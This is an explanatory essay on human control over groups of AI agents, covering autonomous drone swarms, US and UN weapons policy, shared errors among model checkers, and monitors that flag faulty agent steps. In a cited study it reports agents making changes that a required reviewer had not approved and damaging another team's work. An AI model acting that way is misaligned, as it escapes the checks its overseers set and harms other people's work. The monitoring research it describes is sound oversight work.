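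Verbruggen reported in 2019 that machines lacked semantic understanding and that researchers disagreed about whether machines would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. That assessment is dated, since language models now follow complicated written instructions. But a cheap drone may not carry such a model, and a model that interprets orders well in tests may still judge badly in the field when an order's wording conflicts with its purpose.

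A machine that did understand the purpose would raise a different problem, because disciplined initiative includes breaking orders. Armies accept this from people they have trained and come to know. For weapons, a safer rule would allow initiative only to do less than ordered. A drone could hold fire or return early if an attack no longer seemed to serve the purpose, but it could never add a target type or leave its area. Some missions would fail under this rule, and an enemy who learned what makes the drones hold fire could imitate it.

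Soldiers can also refuse. The Army expects commanders, staffs and subordinates to ensure that their actions comply with the law, so each person who receives an unlawful order is a possible check on it. If each of ten soldiers independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Ten drones running the same software, with the same 10% chance, would probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal would stay at 10%. The true difference is smaller because real soldiers influence each other and one refusal may not stop the rest. Designers could make drones that reject certain orders more reliably than people do, but they would have to anticipate those orders, and someone would have to prevent the commander from switching the restriction off.

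Finally, a soldier who abuses delegated authority may face punishment, and that prospect gives the commander some assurance in advance. Punishment cannot deter a drone, so the commander has to get that assurance from tests, which become less informative with each change to the software. Trust in a soldier also takes time to build, but the commander does not usually have to start over, as may happen after a software update.

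### Aegis and Patriot

People other than the commander may set the limits, as two American air-defence systems illustrate. Before each new mission with Aegis, which protects ships, commanders write a doctrine that determines how the system may operate in particular situations. A person must also insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose among several pre-programmed modes on a display and have much less scope to adapt them. Verbruggen reports the view that Aegis is meant to capture the intent of the mission's commander, while Patriot embodies the intent of its designers and testers.

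Both arrangements put people in charge, and a system that follows its designers' reasons can satisfy the tracking condition. But designers choose the system's modes long before anyone knows where it will operate. An operator who selects a mode may not know what the designers assumed about, for example, civilian air traffic. This can create a responsibility gap between the designers and the operator.

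Individual settings also have a disadvantage, because a commander may pick a combination that nobody has tested. Testers can examine four fixed modes thoroughly, but five settings with four options each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The Aegis approach therefore gives more control only to commanders who have the training and time to work out what their settings will do.

Swarm operators face a similar choice. They can pick a ready-made behaviour, which is like operating Patriot, or adjust the swarm's parameters, which is closer to operating Aegis but has effects that are harder to predict.

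### A mission order for ten drones

The following invented order shows how far limits can go. Each of the ten drones carries one warhead.

- **Purpose:** Stop rocket launchers from shelling the river crossing while civilians leave the town.
- **End state:** No launcher in the area can fire on the crossing.
- **Targets:** Two named types of rocket launcher and nothing else.
- **Area:** A rectangle of 3 by 2 kilometres east of the river, excluding everything within 300 metres of the hospital.
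- **Time:** 05:00 to 05:40.
- **Number of attacks:** At most four by the whole group.
- **Lost contact:** Drones that lose contact with the commander keep to these limits and return at 05:40.
- **Reserved for the commander:** Any change to the targets, area, time or number of attacks.

The drones can check everything except the purpose and the end state, which are there for the people who set the limits.

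Limits on area and time are easier to apply to a group than a limit on the number of attacks. If every drone stays within the area and time limits, the group does too. But suppose the drones count attacks by radio and jamming splits them into two groups of five. Neither group receives reports of the other's attacks, so each may make four, for a total of eight. Every drone would have followed the order based on the information it had. The commander could prevent this by authorising four particular drones in advance, but if the enemy shot down two of them, only two attacks would remain.

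Even when all the limits hold, they exclude only some harms:

| Possible harm | Does the order exclude it? |
|---|---|
| An attack in the town west of the river | Yes, if navigation works |
| An attack at 06:00, after rescue workers have arrived | Yes |
| A fifth attack | Yes, if only four drones have authority to attack |
| An attack on a farm lorry that looks like a launcher | No |
| An attack on a real launcher with civilians sheltering beside it | No |
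| An attack on a crew that is trying to surrender | No |
| A drone that crashes into a house on the way | No |
| Four attacks whose wreckage blocks every road out of the town | No |

The last harm is the most typical of a group. Each attack might be acceptable alone, and no drone would have blocked more than one road, but together the attacks would trap the people the mission was meant to help escape. The commander could add a rule to keep the northern road open, but only if they foresaw the need for it.

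Limits also affect how often the drones make mistakes. Suppose they inspect 200 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers, and their software recognises 90% of launchers but mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. On average, it would identify 9 real launchers and 190 × 0.01 = 1.9 false ones, so about 17% of the apparent launchers would be something else. If the drones chose among the apparent launchers at random, an average of 0.7 of the four attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. If a larger area contained twice as many other vehicles but no more launchers, that average would rise to 1.2. The cap on attacks limits the total damage, and a small, well-chosen area makes each attack more likely to be right, but the drones could still attack a vehicle they had misidentified.

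### The attack near Bakhmut

Ukraine has reportedly used a group of drones under an order much looser than this one. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier, apparently a one-time test, in which ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. They killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous drone attack. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area.

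On this account, the operators decided where the drones would attack and when to launch them, but did not choose the individuals who died. If Kokhanovskyy meant "everything" literally, restricting the area was the main safeguard, and the operators relied on only enemy soldiers being there. That may be a reasonable assumption about a field at the front, at least for a short time, but restricting the area does not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering inside it.

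The evidence is thin, because a drone maker has an interest in making the technology sound effective and the account does not establish that the ten drones coordinated with each other. If they only attacked at the same time, they were what Verbruggen calls a "proto-swarm", and we can learn little from the attack about control over cooperating machines.

Most drone attacks in Ukraine still involve many human decisions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a typical strike by a single drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS thinks nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else, from its route to its method of attack, though Russia has come closest.

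A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it in flight. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A restriction on target types would not have prevented these deaths, because the drone never reached its target.

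### American policy

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A salvo sent to destroy a particular line of tanks would therefore probably count as semi-autonomous, while the ten drones in the sample order would be autonomous, because they decide which vehicles are launchers.

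The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that a weapon's design let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. American officials take human judgment to include decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is close to Ekelhof's distributed control. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons has a duty of care under the directive. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and the weapons must pass another review before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent case, but U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* now requires the secretary to report waivers.

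One requirement amounts to command by limits. A system must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. With a group, the effect of this requirement depends on what counts as the system. If one of ten drones strays outside the area, stopping that drone may be enough, but all ten should stop if a shared map misled it.

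On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to CSIS, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms the order for an update. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum aims to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations under it. The Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new guidance on the command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

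People disagree about what the update should change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a limited update to definitions that people cannot agree on. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that directs many drones without being part of any of them. This would be an improvement for groups of drones. If a central program chooses the targets and each drone flies where it is sent, a reviewer who inspects only the drones will miss the most important decision. However, CSIS would include every military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which could cover so many programs that senior officials would have little time for each. CSIS also wants faster adoption of autonomy, but a wider definition would slow adoption unless the reviews became lighter.

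The administration also wants manufacturers to set fewer limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had pressured Anthropic, which refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Of the two air-defence systems, the policy moves towards Aegis, because it lets commanders rather than manufacturers decide what a weapon may do. That makes responsibility clearer, but it also removes a restriction that a careless commander could not have switched off.

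### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2026 its expert group produced a draft text that, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes it, covers human control both before and during a weapon's deployment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once jamming cuts the link to a weapon, only the decisions made before launch remain, and that the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article mentions no provision specific to groups of weapons, but it is short and mostly about liability, so this is weak evidence that the draft has none.

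The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, the member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

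The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that humanitarian concerns have to be balanced against states' defence interests. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that human approval of each attack would count as meaningful control, but argues that this would give up the military advantage of autonomy, since human decisions can be slower and prone to mistakes.

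Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. Supporters argue that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes growing support for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

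Groups of weapons make Russia's position harder to defend. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the laws of war treat each attack as the result of a discrete decision, but in a networked group the choice of target may emerge from the interaction of many sensors and machines. Defenders of existing law can reply that the launch is the decision, and that operators answer for the precautions they took at that point. That reply is reasonably convincing for a brief attack on a small area, such as the field near Bakhmut, but weak for a group that searches a large area for hours, because the people who launch it know much less about what it will find.

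The content of a treaty would matter as much as its legal form. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict. Such a ban would probably affect decentralised swarms most, since they are the hardest to predict. Rules about target types, areas and durations would allow more of these swarms. However, a limit on the number of attacks would do little unless it applied to the whole swarm and still held after its members lost contact with one another.

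## Dividing roles and authority as a safeguard

If a swarm is divided in two, a cap on attacks can fail because each half can use the whole allowance. One remedy is to split the authority to act so that no member can complete a dangerous act alone. Organisations have long divided work among people to prevent harm, although dividing work among many agents can also hide it.

### What a second person adds

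Separation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people. In a well-run accounts office, the employee who registers suppliers cannot also release payments, so no single employee can invent a supplier and pay it. The two-person rule requires two people for the same step. The officers who launch American land-based nuclear missiles must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

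Among people, having a second person check decisions works only if nobody can bypass the checker, and the checker looks at the evidence directly and knows enough to recognise a fault. It also makes dishonesty riskier, because a thief has to recruit a colleague who may refuse or report the plan.

Agents meet some of these conditions better than people do. A program can block every payment that lacks two approvals, without making exceptions for friends or rushed requests. Whether the second agent checks the evidence depends on the design. In the finance office that Rahman and colleagues simulated, four agents had to check each transfer, but a wrong risk rating still got through. The deterrent against dishonesty is the weakest point, for the same reasons as with drones. Copies of one model tend to obey or refuse together, and they face no punishment.

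The example from here on is an invented hospital team. A drafting agent turns doctors' notes into medication orders. Two checking agents compare each dose with the patient's record, and a dispensing agent prepares the medicine only if both approve. A pharmacist is in charge of the system.

### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose each checker misses a wrong dose with probability m. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. Then:

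probability that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that two independent checkers both miss. The second is the extra overlap from errors they have in common.

| Each checker misses | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of faults | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5% of faults | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5% |

If each checker misses 10% of wrong doses, a single checker lets through 100 of every 1,000. Two checkers let through 10 if their misses are independent and 55 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. Halving each checker's miss rate would reduce the 55 to about 26, which is slightly better than the 33 or so that would result from halving the correlation.

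Two checkers can miss the same error because they reason alike or because they rely on the same wrong information. Suppose a nurse enters a child's weight of 40 pounds as 40 kilograms. Both checkers do the arithmetic correctly and approve more than twice the right dose. Replacing one of them with a different model would not help unless the new model flagged the weight as doubtful, but a checker that took the weight from the ward's scales could catch the mistake.

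### How often language models err together

Different models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

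Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

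effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Adding more similar models would never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

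People also make the same mistakes as each other, so the fair comparison is with a human panel. Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This probably overstates how independent people's errors are, because the tests defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make was not counted. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may miss fewer faults, but the finding about accurate models gives little reason to expect their remaining errors to be more independent.

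Pairing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge the same statements, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Differences in accuracy between individual models were large enough to outweigh the benefit of lower correlation.

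Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. An evaluator asks each checker separately whether a dose is above the safe maximum, and whether it is at or below it. Only one of these can be true, so if both checkers say yes to both questions, they must have made an error in common. The test cannot detect a shared error when both checkers give the same wrong answer without contradicting themselves, so a good result does not show that their errors are independent.

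Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk for a larger panel. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some may reflect errors in the answer key, but a panel is meant to guard against this kind of shared failure.

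Most of these studies are about majority votes. The two-person rule gives each person a veto, which makes it more promising than the voting results suggest. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so if all 15 had to agree, a wrong answer could have passed on at most 1.6%.

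Giving checkers a veto leads to false alarms. If each of 15 checkers wrongly objected to 5% of safe orders, independently of the others, they would block 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of all safe orders. Two checkers would block about 10%. The hospital's pharmacist would have to review the blocked orders, and would soon have too many to review carefully.

### Which team structure contains errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of team structures. It covers 260 combinations of model, structure and task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

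| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately; nobody compares their results | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate and seek consensus | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages between workers | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

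The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work came from coordination failures, not how many times as often independent agents failed. Kim and colleagues derived it from the execution record (the log of messages, tool calls and decisions that a group leaves behind). Using failed tasks instead, they estimated an amplification of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply 1.2 for independent agents and about 1.0 for the other teams. The measure behind the 17.2 figure also did not predict success by itself once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

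The comparison still supports checking agents' work. Independent agents left out necessary context in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. But nobody checked the independent agents' work, because a program simply joined their outputs together. Their poor results are therefore stronger evidence that someone should compare the work than that a central orchestrator must do it. Hybrid teams, which had the most elaborate structure, had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

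Performance depended more on the task than on the team's structure. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. They did 50.3% worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

Later work complicates the case for a central orchestrator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled errors like an infection and found that they spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly in decentralised ones. In its model, an error grows at first if

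β·ρ > δ

where β is the rate at which an error passes along a link, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links). For an orchestrator with two-way links to four workers, ρ is 2, so an error grows if β is more than half of δ.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests how both results could be right. An orchestrator can keep an error from spreading by comparing its workers' reports with independent evidence. But if it sends all of them the same false premise, the error spreads to every worker, and if it summarises badly, it can erase a worker's correct finding.

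Where an error enters may therefore matter more than how the team is organized. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) planted errors in six kinds of team that answered factual questions. An error in the task description that all agents received reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, while an error given to one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4. The child's wrong weight is a shared error, so a third or fourth checking agent would receive the same record.

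Teams without a central commander can also do better when communication is unreliable. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated teams defending a perimeter under five network conditions. Intruders broke through in 15% of cases against a team that divided its targets by auction, 29% against independent agents and 32% against a team with a central commander. The auction team settled conflicts with a fixed procedure outside the language models. When the researchers gave a cheap model more authority over the bids, breaches rose by 38 percentage points. The simulation was deliberately simple, but the results suggest that part of the auction team's advantage came from its fixed rules rather than from decentralisation.

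Designers need to look for faults in any team structure, but the type of structure helps them decide where to look. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that agents working in sequence tend to lose information as they pass it along. In centralised teams, the hub's checks gradually stop matching what its workers are doing, and decentralised agents wait for one another or confuse their roles. The hospital team works mostly in sequence, so its designers should first test whether a warning in the doctor's notes reaches the last step.

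### Authority limited to the task

Separation of duties can also fail because agents help one another. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested pairs of agents with separate tasks in a shared workspace, where a reviewer was supposed to approve any change one agent needed from the other. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents made such changes without review in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on a second, always within their own permissions. In tasks where the obvious change would damage an absent team's work, 43.7% of the unreviewed changes caused that damage, although a safe alternative existed. The rate varied from almost zero for one model to about three quarters for another. Telling agents to change only what their own task required stopped the unreviewed changes. The agents asked for help still completed their own work, but those that needed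 help completed none of theirs while the reviewer was away.

Separation of duties is meant to cause this delay, since work should stop when a required check is missing. But a hospital could not let urgent medicine wait for long, so it would need a second pharmacist on call. It should also enforce the limits in software instead of relying on instructions. The dispensing agent should have permission to prepare approved orders but not to edit any order, even if another agent asks for a correction that looks sensible.

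### Five positions for people

Dividing authority among agents does not settle where people should fit in the team. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns and the mental demands of each. The last column of the table applies each pattern to the hospital team.

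| Pattern | What people do | What they need | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time control | One person directs or supervises the machine | Awareness of the current situation | The pharmacist reviews each order |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | Several people share control | Full awareness between them | A doctor, a nurse and the pharmacist pool what they know |
| 3. Prior control | People give precise instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee situations | The pharmacist lists medicines, doses and patients for automatic release |
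| 4. Goal-based control | People set a goal beforehand | Foresight, and an understanding of how the system pursues goals | The pharmacist tells the team to keep patients' pain low overnight |
| 5. Human–machine teaming | People and machines consult each other as needed | Justified trust, built up over time | Agents handle routine orders and call the pharmacist about doubtful ones |

The crew of a Reaper drone fits the second pattern. A pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst each know part of the situation, so control depends on them talking to each other. The Harpy, a munition that circles in search of a radar with a particular signature, fits the third. It searches for at most two hours, so its operator only has to foresee what could happen in that time. Van Diggelen and colleagues also imagine a drone that photographs a village on a route chosen to avoid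 sacred buildings. If it meets a funeral procession that nobody anticipated, the person who planned the route may have lost control.

The hospital might face a similar problem if a shortage forced it to buy a medicine at twice the usual concentration, because instructions written in millilitres would then double the dose. Goal-based control is worse here because the pharmacist would also have to predict how the agents weigh pain relief against the risk of slowing a patient's breathing. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise designers to choose a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason, since it is harder to design and test and makes responsibility harder to assign. The hospital could reasonably use prior control for paracetamol and real-time control for opioids and children's doses.

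The patterns are less informative about what happens inside a group. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow the machine in the first pattern to be a whole swarm, as long as people can think of it as a single system. The pharmacist who reviews each final order has real-time control in this sense, but may see two approvals without learning that both relied on the same wrong patient weight. The hospital has to make its checkers independent as a separate part of the design.

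### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something that engineers can build. They propose four properties for a system of people and AI agents:

- It has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within them.
- People and agents have appropriate and compatible representations of what they are dealing with.
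- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the agents' actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property adds a moral limit to a technical one. Engineers of driverless cars already specify the roads and weather their cars can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify what a system ought to do as well. They give the example of a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but should not be. The hospital's agents may be able to calculate a dose of morphine for a dying patient, but the hospital could still exclude such orders because the right dose depends on how the patient weighs relief against staying alert.

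Checking the example team against the other properties reveals faults. The pharmacist may take "approved" to mean that someone has confirmed the patient's weight, when it only means that the dose fits the record. This violates the second property even if every agent works as designed. If the pharmacist has to review 300 orders an hour, they have 12 seconds for each and would be responsible for far more wrong doses than they could prevent. The hospital would have to reduce the load or accept more of the responsibility itself. To meet the fourth property, each order could carry the names of the doctor who requested it and the pharmacist who approved the rule for releasing it, but both must also know what they are responsible for.

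The properties are useful for finding faults, but they give no thresholds for deciding, for example, whether 30 orders an hour would be few enough. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, add that designers cannot specify every relevant condition of a complex environment in advance. For example, a rule that keeps the agents out of the children's ward fails when a shortage of beds puts a child in an adult ward. A rule based on age would work, but the designers would have to think of it first.

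### Control as a product of collaboration

Tsamados and colleagues argue more broadly that control should come from collaboration between people and AI agents, and that supervision by humans alone is increasingly inadequate. Supervisors are known to have trouble taking over from automated systems. This contributed to the 2009 crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris, whose pilots could not work out what had failed. Systems built on large general-purpose models make the problem worse because they produce output faster than people can check it. Their behaviour is also hard to predict, so supervisors may not know what an error would look like.

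Tsamados and colleagues distinguish negative control, in which people step in only to correct a fault, from positive control, in which people contribute throughout and tasks move between people and agents as the situation changes. Positive control requires a shared understanding of tasks, roles and limitations, and good communication in both directions. In the hospital, a checking agent might report that a patient's kidney results are two days old. The pharmacist could order a new test, take over that patient's prescriptions and leave more of the routine orders to the agents. The pharmacist would then understand the case before a dangerous order arrived.

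Van Diggelen and colleagues agree that teaming is the best long-term prospect for complex situations, but they thought the AI of the time was incapable of it. That assessment is now dated, because language-model agents work in large teams. The favours that agents did for one another suggest that they cooperate readily enough but often lack regard for people outside the exchange.

Collaboration also conflicts with separation of duties. If roles change during the work, an agent that drafted an order might later check it. The hospital can avoid this by letting tasks move while keeping the authority to release medicine fixed, so that whoever drafted an order, human or agent, cannot approve it.

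The conflict over independence is harder to resolve, because a shared understanding helps a team coordinate but also makes its members more likely to miss the same faults. A pharmacist who reads the agents' reasoning first may overlook what they overlooked, which would raise the correlation r in the two-checker formula for the human checker as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording whether agents see each other's tentative conclusions before forming their own. The same precaution makes sense for people. For the most dangerous medicines, the pharmacist could choose a dose from the patient's weight and test results before seeing what the agents propose.

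## Monitoring the whole group and finding the faulty step

Even with independent checks, a wrong dose will occasionally get through. The hospital wants to notice the error while the agents are still working or, failing that, to find out afterwards where it began. Both depend on the group's execution record.

### What an execution record must contain

An investigator needs to know four things about every step: which agent acted, on whose request, with which inputs, and under which authority.

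*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a lasting identifier for each running copy of an agent, since copies of one model would otherwise look alike in the log. Each request should be traceable through every agent that passed the task on to the person who started it. The log should also record each agent's inputs, including its instructions and the exact data it received, and its authority, meaning what it had permission to do and what it had a duty to check. Without a record of authority, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, nobody can distinguish an agent that merely passed on a wrong value from one that had the information and the duty to reject it.

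Suppose a patient receives 50 mg of morphine instead of 5 mg. Each of the four agents has kept a complete log of its own actions, and every entry is true:

| Log | Entries about order 71 |
|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Wrote the order; updated it after a second note from the doctor |
| Checker A | Compared the dose with the patient's record; approved |
| Checker B | Compared the dose with the patient's record; approved |
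| Dispensing agent | Found two approvals; prepared 50 mg |

Checker A correctly approved the first version of order 71, which was for 5 mg. The doctor then asked only for a later time, but the drafting agent wrote 50 mg by mistake when it updated the order. Checker B saw only the new version and missed the error. The dispensing agent counted two approvals, although they were for different versions. The remedy is to cancel approvals whenever an order changes. The hospital can work this out only if the logs share a version number or contain the text that each checker received. Otherwise, it might conclude that both checkers missed the same error and replace one of them with a different model.

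*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three general difficulties of this kind. Investigators have to match events across logs in different formats. Agents along the way may summarise or drop what the person originally authorised. All the logs have to remain available and consistent long enough for someone to reconstruct the order of events. The paper cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

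### Raising an alarm during a run

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to watch a group of agents and interrupt it at the first serious error. It works as follows:

1. After each turn, the model receives the task, a list of the available tools, and everything the agents have written and done so far. It does not receive any later steps or the outcome.
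2. It either lets the run continue or raises an alarm.
3. An alarm halts the run and names the faulty step, the responsible agent and a short reason. The faulty step may be the latest one or an earlier one.

The model evaluates a turn after an agent has taken it, so even a quick alarm can only prevent what comes next. If the faulty turn sent a payment, the alarm comes too late to stop it.

The researchers collected 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs on coding, mathematics and research questions. They trained the model on 1,940 of these runs and kept the other 332 for testing. They created many of the failures by inserting an error into a successful run, so they knew where it was. For natural failures, a language model proposed possible faulty steps in five separate attempts and checked each proposal three times. The researchers kept a proposal only if at least two checks confirmed it.

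Training had two stages. First, the model learned from pairs of records that differed by a single turn. One stopped just before the error, so the right choice was to continue, and the other included the error, so the right choice was an alarm. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards for naming the right agent and a step close to the right one. For a true step k and a predicted step p, the reward for the step was

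exp(−(p − k)² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for an exact match and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by σ.

The test used 163 failed and 169 successful runs. The researchers also restarted the failed runs from just before the step that each model named, and gave the responsible agent the model's diagnosis.

| Model on watch | Failed runs in which it named the exact step | Successful runs it interrupted | Failed runs that succeeded after a restart |
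|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 59.5% | 2.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 85.8% | 44.2% |

AgentForesight's main advantage is that it raises few false alarms. This matters even more in normal use, where most runs succeed. If 20 of 1,000 runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, AgentForesight would raise about 15 alarms on failing runs and 23 on successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 17 on failing runs and 423 on successful ones, and a human reviewer would soon start to ignore its alarms.

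However, the alarms are often late or missing. AgentForesight raised none in 38 of the 163 failed runs. In the other 125, it raised 50 alarms directly after the faulty step, 44 one turn later, 28 more than one turn later and 3 too early. Late alarms can still name the right step, so the 59.5% makes the system look more timely than it is. The restart results are encouraging, but the test did not include restarts without a diagnosis, so some runs may have succeeded only because they had a second chance. Restarting a run also would not help a hospital once the patient had taken the medicine.

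In one false alarm, during a mathematics task, an agent's tool reported that 13 did not equal the expected answer, 11. AgentForesight treated the report as a serious error, but the agent corrected itself in its next turn. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn that such alarms can halt useful work. They advise operators to display the model's confidence instead of using the model as an automatic kill switch, and to add a human reviewer or a graded response where safety is critical. *CatchBench* (2026) addresses a similar concern by setting a false-alarm budget for live warnings in its tests.

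### The decisive error

Once a run has failed, investigators can use the whole record. The task of finding which agent and which step caused the failure is called failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave it a precise target, the decisive error. This is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success:

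decisive step = min { t : the run fails, but succeeds if step t is corrected }

Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 groups of language-model agents trying to answer difficult research questions. Of these runs, 126 came from groups assembled by software and had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

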